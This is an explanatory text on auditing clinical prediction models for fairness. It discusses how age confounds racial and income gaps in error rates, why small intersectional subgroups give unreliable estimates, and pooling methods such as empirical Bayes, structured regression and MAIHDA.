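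Teeple and colleagues name younger age as a possible mechanism. Age had the second-largest effect of the model's inputs, and white patients were older than Black patients by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. If ages followed a bell curve, about 63% of white patients would be older than the average Black patient. As in the first example, the FNR varied by age. The model missed 71% of deaths in the youngest quarter of patients (under 48) and between 36% and 42% in the other three quarters.

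Age probably explains only part of the racial gap in FNR. Moving 1% of a group's deaths from the older quarters to the youngest raises its FNR by about a third of a point. For age to explain the whole gap, the share of deaths in the youngest quarter would need to be about 15 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients. The published error rates imply that this quarter contained only about 9% of all deaths, so it would have to contain something like 19% of Black deaths and 4% of white deaths. That difference seems too large for groups whose ages overlap so much, although this rough calculation ignores age differences within each quarter. FNRs by race within narrow age bands would show directly how much of the gap age explains.

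The difference by income is harder to explain by age. The FNR was 50% for patients from the poorest quarter of ZIP codes and 31% for those from the richest. This gap is almost four times as large as the racial gap. The 31% is lower than the FNR in any of the four age groups, so no mixture of those groups could produce it. Something other than age must have helped the model find dying patients from rich neighbourhoods. The FNR was 57% for Medicaid patients and 41% for Medicare patients, but this comparison is much less informative because Medicare patients are mostly over 65.

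Missing data is another possible explanation. In the doctoral dissertation *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, Teeple (2023) tried several ways of handling missing laboratory results in a palliative care mortality model. None eliminated the racial disparities. The disparities were largest when the model included an input marking whether a result was missing, which would have directed more palliative care to white patients. The effects of age and missing results can also combine if younger patients have fewer tests.

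The 2023 study found no consistent differences in AUROC between groups, but AUROC also depends on the mix of ages in each group. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* reports that a model of high blood pressure in Chile had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but only 0.74 to 0.76 within each of three age bands. A group with a wider spread of ages can therefore have a higher AUROC even if its predictions are no better at any age.

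### Readmission models with errors in the opposite direction

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) evaluates models that predict unplanned readmission within 30 days, using 10.6 million hospital discharges of adults in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. Black patients were younger than white patients by an average of 7 years in Maryland (54.0 against 61.4) and 12 years in Florida (51.1 against 63.1). The false negative rate (FNR) was lower for Black patients in every model and both states, which is the opposite of what we would expect if younger age always led models to miss more patients. The table gives the results for Florida.

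| Model | Uses age | FNR, white | FNR, Black | FPR, white | FPR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | No | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| HOSPITAL (modified) | No | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% |
| CMS measure, original | Yes | 47% | 28% | 34% | 47% |
| CMS measure, retrained | Yes | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% |

LACE and HOSPITAL are short point scores based on information such as the length of the hospital stay. The third model, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), uses age and more than 100 other variables. Wang and colleagues tested this model with its original coefficients and again after retraining it on half of their data.

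The reversal cannot be mainly due to the first two models leaving out age. A model without age cannot lower a patient's predicted risk for being young, but the CMS measure uses age and its errors go in the same direction. In Florida, its gaps in FNR are larger than those of the first two models. The CMS figures cover only patients with general medical conditions, so the models are not strictly comparable.

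The outcome being predicted is a better explanation. Death within six months becomes much more common with age, so younger groups get lower scores. Readmission depends more on chronic illness and earlier hospital stays, and Black patients had more chronic illness despite being younger. Their observed readmission rate in Florida was also higher, at 17.1% against 13.9%. A group with higher scores has more patients above the threshold, which lowers its FNR and raises its FPR. In the palliative care study, the published figures imply that a slightly smaller share of Black patients than white patients died, about 11% against 12%.

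Age may still be distorting the readmission results. If the scores rise with age, the Black patients' younger age lowers their scores, and a comparison at equal ages would show an even lower FNR for them. Testing this would require results by race within age bands. FNRs were also 3 to 7 points lower in the low-income group, but those patients were only about two years younger than the rest, so age can explain little of this difference.

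A higher false negative rate among white patients does not necessarily mean that the models serve them worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that white and better-off patients may return to hospital more readily when their risk is low, and that Black and poorer patients may put off care they need. Some false positives among Black and poorer patients would then be ill people who needed to return to hospital but did not. This is plausible, but the study has no direct measure of unmet need.

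### A Scottish score with good calibration and unequal errors

The SPARRA score estimates the risk of emergency admission within a year for about 80% of Scotland's population, and family doctors use it to plan preventive care. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, examined version 3 of the score in 4.3 million people, counting either an emergency admission or a death within the year as an event. The score was well calibrated in nearly all the groups they compared, with ethnicity as the exception. Their ethnicity data deserve little weight, because 22% of people are recorded as non-white, several times the share in Scotland's census.

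Their error rates use a different denominator from the FNR and FPR elsewhere in this text. Their "false negative rate" is the share of people below the threshold who went on to have an event, usually called the false omission rate. This rate can differ between groups even when every score is correct. For example, if a doctor's threshold is 10% and everyone below it has a risk of 8% in one group and 2% in another, the false omission rates are 8% and 2%. The rate was higher in people over 65 than in people under 25, as expected with good calibration, since older people below the threshold tend to be closer to it.

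Thoma and colleagues then recalculated the rates as if the groups had the same mix of age, sex and neighbourhood deprivation. The effect of this adjustment varied:

- The false omission rate was higher in urban than in rural areas, and adjustment reduced the gap. In the charts of the preprint by Thoma and colleagues, it falls from roughly 1 percentage point at most to less than half a point.
- The rate was higher on the mainland than on the islands, and adjustment widened the gap, from under 1 point at most to roughly 1.5. Islanders are older on average, which had been hiding part of the difference.
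- The share of flagged people who had no event was higher in the least deprived fifth of neighbourhoods than in the most deprived fifth. Adjustment left this gap almost unchanged.

The analysis adjusted for all three factors together, so the results do not isolate the effect of age. They do show, in one real dataset, that the same adjustment can shrink one gap and enlarge another.

Thoma and colleagues conclude that the differences are not a flaw in the score. They think doctors should know about the differences, but developers should not try to remove them, because equalizing error rates would make the score less accurate overall without clearly benefiting anyone. Leaving the differences in place seems right when a doctor wants to find the people most likely to need emergency care, but the study did not examine what care people received after a high or low score. Scotland has since developed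 a fourth version of the score, which *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes as better at ranking and calibration.

### The case for and against adjusting for age

The main argument for adjusting for age is that it helps to identify the cause of a disparity, which determines the remedy. If a model misses young patients of every race, developers could collect more data on them, which would help young white patients too. If it misses Black patients more often than white patients of the same age, that remedy would still leave a racial gap.

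Research on health outcomes also suggests that unadjusted comparisons can hide inequality. *The Target Study* (2022) measured racial differences in uncontrolled high blood pressure in Maryland. It adjusted for age and sex because the Black patients were younger, and ignoring this could mask the disparity. *Estimating Racial Disparities in Emergency General Surgery* (2022) found a clear racial disparity once it compared patients of similar age and sex. Neither study concerns prediction models, but the arithmetic is the same as in the second example.

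The argument against adjusting for age is that the model misses these patients either way. In the first example, 45 of every 100 Black patients who die are never offered a palliative care consultation. That harms them even if the model would also have missed white patients of the same age. Adjusting for age may also hide the effects of poverty and discrimination, if these are part of the reason Black patients are dying at 58. A hospital that sees an adjusted gap of zero could conclude that it has nothing to fix.

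Some statisticians adjust only for factors they consider fair to adjust for. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) treats only age and sex as "allowable", because adjusting for a factor such as income would hide part of the inequality under study. In the emergency surgery paper, for example, Black patients did worse than comparable white patients across all hospitals, but not substantially worse than comparable white patients in the same hospital. Adjusting for the hospital therefore removes most of a disparity that may come largely from differences in which hospitals people can get to.

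Age does not fit this scheme easily in comparisons of a model's errors. The Target Study counted age as allowable because being younger did not disadvantage the Black patients and should have helped their blood pressure. With a palliative care model, being younger is a disadvantage because it lowers a patient's score and makes a miss more likely. Whether a factor is allowable can also depend on the question. In an example from *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (2025), adjusting for cancer stage makes sense when comparing who received the right treatment, but could hide the effects of late diagnosis when comparing survival. By the same logic, an auditor should adjust for age when checking whether the model treats similar patients alike, but not when checking who goes without care. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*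 (2026) notes that a statistical split of a gap may not match what the people concerned consider unjust.

Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole patient population to match a subgroup on a characteristic such as age, then comparing the model's performance in the two groups. In US census data, adjusting for the models' inputs in this way explained more of the differences between racial groups for a model that predicts income than for one that predicts enrolment in public health insurance. But they warn that the method cannot distinguish unavoidable errors from those of a badly built model. For example, a model trained on too few young patients might miss 60% of deaths under 65 in both races, when a better one would miss 40%. After adjustment for age the racial gap would be zero, but the poor fit would still harm Black patients more, because more of them die young. Pfohl and colleagues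 recommend reporting adjusted results alongside the ordinary comparison.

An unadjusted gap in error rates also does not show that a hospital should equalise them. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that recommends lung cancer screening for people with a risk of at least 2%. The model misses 10% of cancers in Black people, 13% in white people, 28% in Asian people and 44% in Hispanic people, because the groups have different distributions of risk. To bring every group's miss rate to about 15%, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.3% for Black people and lower it to 1.1% for Hispanic people. Some Black people would then lose a scan likely to benefit them, and some Hispanic people would get one likely to do more harm than good. This objection is weaker in palliative care, where an unnecessary conversation does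 far less harm than an unnecessary biopsy, and a lower threshold for younger patients might be worth the extra consultations.

The most useful audit would report the raw gap, the gap at each age and the standardised gap. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) comes fairly close to this in a related field. It reports raw and standardised gaps in error rates for Anterior's software, which helps to decide whether insurers approve treatments in advance. The standardised gaps by sex, age and socioeconomic status fell well within the company's preset tolerance of 5 percentage points in either direction. The company had too little data to determine whether the gaps by race did too, and some of the confidence intervals extended beyond the tolerance. Most hospitals would also have too little data if they split small groups by age.

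## How small do combined groups get, and what does that do to the results?

In a sample of 5,000 American hospital patients with diabetes, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and six were Hispanic women over 80. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses this sample, drawn from the records of 130 hospitals, to audit a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The paper splits the patients by sex, four age bands and four racial categories, which makes 32 groups. Eight had fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25. The paper does not split patients by income. Dividing every group into richer and poorer patients would double the number of groups and roughly halve their size.

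### Events set the precision

A false negative rate (FNR) is calculated only from patients who have the outcome. If one in ten of the diabetes patients returned to hospital, about 62 of the 620 women over 80 would return. There would be a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of the six Hispanic women over 80 returned, in which case their FNR would be undefined.

Even a large dataset can contain few events if the outcome is rare. Lee and Jun (2026), in *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk*, tested a model that predicts low blood sodium in 648,586 South Koreans aged 65 and over, of whom 686 had the outcome. The 46,001 people on Medical Aid, the programme for those on low incomes, had 82 events. At the researchers' threshold, the model missed 37% of all events. If it missed the same share of the Medical Aid events (30 of 82), the 95% interval for that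 share would run from 27% to 47%.

Most combined groups have far fewer than 82 events. If a model misses 8 of 20 events, its estimated FNR is 40%, with an interval from 22% to 61%, so the true rate could plausibly be about one in five or three in five. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of events grows and the observed FNR stays at 40%. These intervals use Wilson's method, which works better in small samples than the textbook formula.

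| Events in the group | Patients needed if 10% have the outcome | 95% interval for the FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 12–77% |
| 20 | 200 | 22–61% |
| 30 | 300 | 25–58% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 31–50% |
| 355 | 3,550 | 35–45% |

The last row shows how many events an auditor needs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the difference between an FNR of 30% and one of 40%. If the comparison group is so large that its FNR is practically known, about 170 events in the small group are enough. A hospital that scores 10,000 patients a year, with 2% of them in the combined group and a 10% event rate, gets 20 such events a year. It would need more than eight years to collect 170 events and almost 18 to collect 355, and would probably have replaced the model by then.

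### The worst of 32 groups

If a model has the same true false negative rate (FNR) of 30% in each of 32 groups, and each group has 20 events, the highest observed FNR will average 52%. It will be 50% or more in about four audits out of five. With five events per group, the highest observed FNR will average 74%, and with 100 it will average about 40%. The worst group's FNR, published on its own, therefore partly reflects how small the groups are.

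*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) explains that the usual summaries of gaps between groups, including those in open-source auditing tools, exaggerate differences because they ignore sampling error. It warns that this can also mislead people who compare one attribute with another. With 640 events and a true FNR of 30% for everyone, chance alone produces an average gap of about 3 percentage points between men and women. If the same events are split across 32 combined groups, the average gap between the highest and lowest is about 41 points. An auditor could conclude that the model is fair by sex but very unfair to combined groups, even though the finer split created the whole contrast. The same effect could explain part of why the gap in Souligne and Subbian's glaucoma study was wider between combined groups than by gender.

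Testing each group for statistical significance can still produce false alarms. At the conventional 5% limit, 32 tests of a model that performs equally well in every group give 1.6 false alarms on average and an 81% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a limit of about 0.16% for each group. An auditor would then need about 730 events in each group, instead of 355, to tell 30% from 40%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups.

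Either correction makes a real problem in a small group harder to detect. Naming a few groups in advance avoids much of this difficulty. An auditor who decides beforehand to test only older Black patients on low incomes runs one test and needs no correction, whereas an auditor who looks at all 32 groups and then tests the worst one does need a correction.

### When a test finds no difference

With 20 events in each of two groups, a test has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference between false negative rates of 30% and 40%. Finding no gap is also weak evidence that the rates are equal. If the model misses 6 of 20 events in both groups, the measured gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 28 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 645 events in each group.

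In the diabetes sample, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in the false negative rate (FNR) by race, age or sex, although the false positive rate (FPR) clearly varied. Because the FNR intervals were so wide, they attribute the lack of detectable FNR variation to the sample size and do not conclude that the model performed equally well for everyone. The FPR was easier to compare because it is calculated from patients who did not return to hospital, who far outnumbered those who did.

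A hospital that counts "no significant difference" as a pass can therefore make almost any model pass by splitting its patients into small enough groups. The confidence interval for the gap between groups is more informative, because it shows how large a disparity is still consistent with the data.

### Minimum sizes and who they leave out

Auditors often leave out small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". The size cutoff varies greatly between studies.

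*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts death among intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. The study combined five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance into 30 groups of 9 to 817 patients. It used a cut-off of five events, and the median group had only five deaths.

Lee and Jun did not interpret results for groups with fewer than 30 events. This excluded the 9,140 people in the veterans' insurance scheme, who had only 15 events. The Medical Aid group had enough events, and its AUROC was 0.669, compared with 0.747 for people with ordinary health insurance. The intervals did not overlap, but the gap between them was so narrow that the researchers treat the difference as a hypothesis to test, not a confirmed disparity.

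Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, adjusted models to work better for combinations of race, ethnicity and gender. They considered only groups that made up at least 0.1% of patients, to keep the adjustment from fitting noise in tiny groups.

All three rules can be applied to the 30 intensive care groups.

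| Rule | Groups kept (of 30) | Patients kept (of 4,400) | Black patients kept (of 472) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% of patients | 30 | 4,400 | 472 |
| At least 5 deaths | 17 | 4,057 | 300 |
| At least 30 deaths | 4 | 2,837 | 0 |

The five-death rule keeps 92% of the patients, including all six groups of white patients, but drops three of the six groups of Black patients. The dropped groups include both groups of Black patients on Medicaid, whom an audit of race and low income most needs to cover. The 30-death rule leaves four groups, all of them white, so the auditor could not compare combined groups by race.

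Groups that meet the five-death rule may still have too few deaths to be informative. Of 113 Black women with Medicare, 18 died, and of 106 Black women with "other" insurance, five died. The model missed one of the 18 deaths (an FNR of 6%, interval 1–26%) and three of the five (60%, interval 23–88%). Al Noman and colleagues warn that the 60% figure is imprecise. The difference may also reflect age more than insurance, because most people on Medicare are over 65.

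A rule based on the share of patients can accept groups with very different amounts of evidence in different hospitals. In the adult emergency department that Lett and colleagues studied, 0.1% of the 160,016 visits is 160 visits, or about 47 admissions at the average admission rate. In the children's hospital they studied, 0.1% of 22,222 visits is 22 visits, or about four admissions. Among American Indian or Alaska Native boys at the children's hospital, one version of the model had an FNR of 13%, with an interval from 0% to 32%.

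Merging small groups gives a more stable estimate, but that estimate may not be accurate for any of them. For example, a model might miss 6 of 10 events among Native American patients and 6 of 30 among Asian patients. Merged into "other", the two groups have a false negative rate (FNR) of 12 out of 40, or 30%. If the hospital's overall FNR is also 30%, the report won't show that the model misses 60% of events among Native American patients. "Other" can also be a large category. In the intensive care data, it accounts for 116 of the 494 deaths, more than the Black, Hispanic and Asian categories combined.

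The model still scores patients whom the auditor leaves out. Himmelreich and colleagues object to a lower standard for small groups, and their objection also applies here, because leaving a group out removes the standard. A better practice is to list every group with its number of events and its interval, however wide, and to label the groups with too few events for a conclusion. Readers can then see whom the audit has not covered.

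Sample-size rules for building models can also leave small groups with very few patients. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses the example of a model that predicts acute kidney injury in intensive care. The recommended minimum is 511 patients, which at the hospital in the example would include about 370 white, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. At the overall risk of 17%, about two of the 13 Asian patients would develop acute kidney injury.

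If the model does not use ethnicity, its predictions are about as precise for Asian patients as for white patients, because it gives the same prediction to everyone with the same measurements. Those predictions can still be wrong for Asian patients. If the model does use ethnicity, the recommended minimum rises to 795, and the uncertainty around an Asian patient's predicted risk is about twice that of a white patient's. This difference is hard to see in the average across all patients because 72% of them are white. Estimating separate effects of old age and poverty within each ethnic group would leave even fewer patients for each estimate.

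### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for choosing between the large-group test and the Bayesian small-group test described earlier. The procedure compares the share of a group that receives a favourable decision with the share among everyone else. It sorts people into four categories by whether they belong to the group and which decision they received. It uses the large-group test if every category contains at least 30 people, and the Bayesian test otherwise.

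They tested the procedure mainly on data about criminal defendants and census data about income, and compared it with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 percentage points. The fixed limit flagged gaps in small groups without enough evidence and missed a clear gap in a large one. For one small group of defendants, it gave opposite results depending on how the researchers happened to split the data.

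They also calculate how large a group must be before the test can show that it is at a disadvantage. If 90% of the whole population gets an unfavourable decision, the group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions. If 35 people each have a 90% chance of an unfavourable decision, all of them will get one about 2.5% of the time, the conventional limit for a difference in one direction. In the palliative care example, the model leaves 85% of patients unflagged, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 23. Even if the model flagged nobody in a group of 22 for a consultation, the test could not rule out chance.

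For the FNR, the minimum is a number of events. If the overall FNR is 40%, a group needs at least five events to show a problem. A group that only just meets the five-death rule can therefore show one only if the model misses every death.

The procedure prevents many false alarms and is better than a fixed limit on the gap. But it has only two verdicts, "violation" and "no significant violation", and a group below the minimum size always gets "no significant violation". An auditor who uses the procedure should report the minimum size next to the verdict. The researchers extend the method to error rates but concentrate on the share of favourable decisions, and the method still needs testing on clinical data.

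### Clean results that could mean three things

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied how audits fail. An audit may find nothing because there is no disparity, because the auditor examined the wrong features, or because the groups were too small, and the result looks the same in each case. To separate these explanations, they simulated patients with 16 diseases, so that they knew how the disparities had arisen. They then audited models across 15 single attributes, such as age, race and income, and three combinations.

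Their measure of disparity is the larger of the gaps in FNR and FPR between two groups. For each attribute they also calculated the smallest gap that an audit could reliably detect:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ events in the smallest group)

With 20 events in the smallest group, the smallest detectable gap in error rates is 41 percentage points. This assumes an error rate of 0.3 and uses a multiplier of 2.8, which corresponds to 80% power at the 5% significance level.

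The smallest age group had about 30 events, and the smallest detectable gap between age groups was 33 points. The largest observed gap averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, so the model would have passed an ordinary audit. But that audit could not have distinguished a model that was fair by age from one with a gap of 11 or even 25 points.

The combination of race and insurance had the largest average gap, 70 points. Its smallest group had about three events, so the smallest detectable gap was 102 points, which is impossible because a gap cannot exceed 100. Roy and colleagues did not test the combinations for significance, because they had not set a minimum group size in advance, and they do not present the 70 points as a finding. Much of the gap could be the worst-group effect, since this combination has 14 groups and a group with three events can only have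 an FNR of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

Ranking by gap size also gave a different order from ranking by statistical significance. Race had a larger gap than food security (27 points against 19), but the racial gap was significant for fewer diseases (11 against 16). The smallest racial group had about nine events, while the smaller of the two food security groups had 123. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the gap, the number of events and the smallest detectable gap together.

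Their detectable gap is only a rough guide. For 12 of the 15 single attributes, the observed gap was smaller than the detectable one, yet several of these gaps were significant for every disease. Area deprivation, for example, had a gap of 54 points and a detectable gap of 67. This can happen because the formula uses only the smallest group, while an attribute's larger groups can provide enough evidence on their own. The simulation cannot show how common such disparities are among real patients.

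### An older group that looked bad but was too uncertain to rank

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, ran into the same difficulty in real intensive care records, from MIMIC-IV and a second database covering 208 American hospitals. The study measures disagreement between models rather than bias. It trained a random forest and a logistic regression to predict death in hospital, and compared their AUROCs within 158 groups that combined characteristics such as age, sex, race and diagnosis. Each group gets a score that rises with the gap between the two AUROCs and with the group's death rate. A high score means that the choice of model matters a great deal for patients already at high risk.

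Patients aged 80 or over with a cardiac diagnosis had the highest score, 0.307, above the preset alarm level of 0.25. But there were only 581 of them, and the interval ran from 0.218 to 0.397, so the true score could be below the alarm level. The 3,386 cardiac patients of all ages had a narrower interval (0.163 to 0.223) but a lower score, 0.193. No group met the full criteria for high priority, with or without the Romano–Wolf correction for multiple testing, which resamples the patients to account for overlap between groups such as these two.

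Adu Bonsu calculated whether each group had enough patients to detect a meaningful difference. There were enough patients in 75% of groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. The two databases held more than 250,000 admissions, with about 50,000 in the test set, so this is strong evidence that an ordinary hospital could not audit three-way groups one at a time.

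Two further checks cast doubt on the ranking of the small groups. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no true difference between the models, the test wrongly detected one 61% of the time. The real groups' ranking by score was also almost uncorrelated (0.03) with their ranking by AUROC gap in a separate set of patients. The 0.307 is the highest of 158 uncertain scores, so it is probably too high for the same reason that the worst of 32 equal groups appears to have an FNR of 52%.

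For high-priority groups, Adu Bonsu recommends collecting more data, restricting the model's use, or applying partial pooling, which moves a small group's noisy estimate towards the pattern in the other groups. But none of the 158 groups qualified as high-priority, so a hospital following this rule would have no guidance on its cardiac patients over 80. Collecting more data and partial pooling would make sense for them anyway, because they had the highest score and too little data to tell whether it was real.

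## How can a model's accuracy in a small group be estimated?

If the hospital's mortality model misses 8 of the 20 older Black patients on low incomes who die, the group's raw false negative rate (FNR) is 40%, with an interval from 22% to 61%. A true rate near 30% or near 50% could produce that raw rate by chance, but if the average FNR across the combined groups is 30% and few groups are far from it, a true rate near 30% is more likely. Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, therefore moves a small group's estimate towards the pattern in the other groups.

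### Empirical Bayes and James–Stein

The empirical Bayes method takes a weighted average of the group's own rate and the overall mean:

pooled estimate = overall mean + w × (observed rate − overall mean)

w = between-group variance ÷ (between-group variance + sampling variance)

The sampling variance measures how much an observed rate varies by chance. For a rate of 40% among 20 deaths, it is 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20 = 0.012. The between-group variance measures how much the groups' true rates differ. If it is 0.004, the true rates typically lie about 6 percentage points from the mean. The weight on the group's own rate is then 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.012) = 0.25, and with a mean of 30%, the pooled estimate is 30 + 0.25 × (40 − 30) = 32.5%.

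The weight rises with the number of deaths. The table uses the same observed FNR of 40% and the same between-group variance.

| Deaths in the group | Weight on the group's own rate | Pooled FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 30.8% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 32.5% |
| 60 | 0.50 | 35.0% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 36.3% |
| 355 | 0.86 | 38.6% |

The auditor doesn't know the between-group variance in advance, so it has to be estimated from the same data. Suppose the observed rates in eight groups of 20 deaths have a variance of 0.016. Chance alone would produce 0.012, and the remaining 0.004 is the estimate. If the observed variance is no larger than chance would produce, the method sets the estimate to zero and gives every group the overall mean. With eight groups of 20 deaths, this would happen in more than a third of audits even if the true between-group variance were 0.004. The hospital would then report the same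 FNR for all eight groups only because it had too little data to tell them apart.

The James–Stein estimator also shrinks each rate towards the mean. In the version that Herlihy and colleagues tested, every group gets the same weight, which is 0.46 in the eight-group example, so the estimate is 34.6%. This works when the groups are about the same size, but otherwise it shrinks the rate for a group with 500 deaths as much as the rate for a group with five. This kind of shrinkage reduces the total error across all groups, but it can make the estimate for a particular group worse.

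### Structured regression

The overall mean is a crude target if the model is known to miss more deaths among Black patients and among patients on low incomes. Structured regression, which Herlihy and colleagues propose, gives each group its own target based on the group's characteristics.

Herlihy and colleagues begin with the raw rate in each of the 32 groups formed by race, age and sex in the diabetes sample, and estimate how noisy each rate is. A tiny group's own data give a poor estimate of its noise. If the model misses none of five events, for example, the usual formula gives a sampling variance of zero, which would mean the rate is known exactly. They therefore combine the noise estimates from all the groups into one figure and divide it by each group's size.

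They then describe each group with 49 features:

- Ten single attributes: four racial categories, four age bands and two sexes.
- Thirty-two full combinations, such as Hispanic women over 80.
- Seven clinical facts. Five are group averages of earlier inpatient, outpatient and emergency visits, number of diagnoses and heart failure. The other two are the shares of patients who did and did not return to hospital.

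A linear regression predicts the groups' rates from these features. It chooses the coefficients that make the following total as small as possible:

sum over groups of (predicted rate − raw rate)² ÷ sampling variance + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients

Dividing by the sampling variance makes the regression fit the results of large groups more closely than those of small groups. The second term, the lasso penalty, shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 therefore comes mainly from the coefficients for Hispanic patients, women and people over 80, each based on many more patients. The coefficient for the exact combination stays at zero unless those six patients' results differ a lot from what the other coefficients predict.

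The penalty λ (lambda) sets the amount of pooling. When λ is zero, the 32 combination features let the regression reproduce every raw rate exactly. When it is very high, every group gets the same average. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation. They split the patients into ten parts with the same mix of groups, fit the regression on nine, check its predictions on the tenth, and repeat this for each part.

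Confidence intervals need a separate procedure because the lasso estimates are deliberately biased, and ordinary intervals around them would be too narrow. After the lasso selects the useful features, a second regression penalises only the features the lasso dropped. The researchers then create many artificial datasets by reshuffling the second regression's errors, refit the regression to each one, and take the interval from the spread of the results.

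To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues trained a readmission model on a quarter of the diabetes records and used its performance on the other 73,988 admissions as the true values. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 and compared each method's estimates with the true values for six measures, including the FNR, the false positive rate (FPR) and the AUROC.

| Method | Accuracy of the estimates | 95% intervals |
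|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | Poor, especially in groups of 25 or fewer | Reliable but wide |
| James–Stein | Much better than raw rates | No standard procedure |
| Empirical Bayes | Much better than raw rates, and marginally the best in larger groups | No standard procedure |
| Structured regression | Much better than raw rates, and usually the best in small groups | Reliable, and up to 20% narrower than for raw rates |
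| Model-based metrics | Clearly worse than the three pooling methods | Narrowest, but they missed the true value too often |

Model-based metrics is an earlier Bayesian method that derives error rates from a model of the score distribution. Its narrow intervals would give an auditor false confidence in those rates.

The three pooling methods perform so similarly that Herlihy and colleagues recommend choosing between them by convenience, which favours structured regression because it provides intervals and statistical tests. Pooling mostly improves the best estimate for a small group and leaves much of the uncertainty. An interval from 22% to 61% would still be about 31 points wide after a 20% reduction in width. The evaluation covered only two domains, hospital readmission and speech recognition, and the hospital data had no measure of income.

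*SureMap* (2024) describes a later method for the same task. The method was always competitive with earlier ones and significantly better in some settings with combined groups. It can also use information from several organisations at once, which improved the estimates in every setting tested, even with only one additional dataset. Two hospitals that use the same prediction model could share their results this way. In clinical work, Adu Bonsu used empirical Bayes as a secondary analysis to stabilise the small-group estimates of disagreement between models.

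### MAIHDA, a method from social epidemiology

Researchers who study health inequality had the same problem with small groups and developed a method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). It treats each person as a member of one combined group, just as education researchers treat pupils as members of schools. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with 33,000 simulated people in 384 groups defined by sex, race, education, income and age.

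An analyst fits two regressions. The first has no explanatory variables and splits the variation in the outcome into differences between groups and differences between people within a group. The variance partition coefficient (VPC) is the share that lies between groups. The second regression adds each attribute without interactions, so any remaining variation between groups comes from combinations of attributes. The proportional change in variance (PCV) is the share of the between-group variation that the separate attributes explain.

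To apply this to a prediction model's misses, an auditor would take the patients who died and use "missed by the model" as the outcome. In the earlier example of eight groups with FNRs of 20% or 40%, the between-group variance is 0.01 and the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the VPC is about 5%. The PCV is 0%, because the separate attributes explain nothing. In the example with FNRs of 35%, 40%, 42% and 47%, the PCV would be 100%. (These figures use the rates directly, whereas MAIHDA normally works with log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes.)

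In this example the model misses twice as many deaths in some groups as in others, even though the VPC is only 5%. The VPC is low because knowing a patient's group does little to help predict whether the model will miss that patient's death. A hospital should not use the VPC to decide whether a disparity matters.

Both regressions also produce pooled estimates, but the first shrinks each group towards the overall mean and the second shrinks it towards the sum of the separate effects. Leckie, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy*, compare the two using reading scores of 5,451 German pupils in 40 groups. One group had only three pupils, immigrant boys whose parents had little education but high-status jobs. Their raw average was 362, while the first regression estimated 438 and the second 458.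 In the second estimate, the three pupils' own scores had a weight of 0.05.

Leckie and colleagues conclude that shrinking towards the additive prediction is the most accurate of the three approaches, particularly when groups are small and the effects of the attributes mostly add up. Their proof assumes that the second regression is correct. They defend this assumption by noting that additive effects usually explain 60–95% of the differences between groups in published studies. In the simulations in *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024), some methods matched MAIHDA under particular conditions but none was more accurate. Most of this evidence concerns health, education and other social outcomes. A prediction model's errors may follow a different pattern, because a threshold can turn additive errors in the score into super-additive FNRs.

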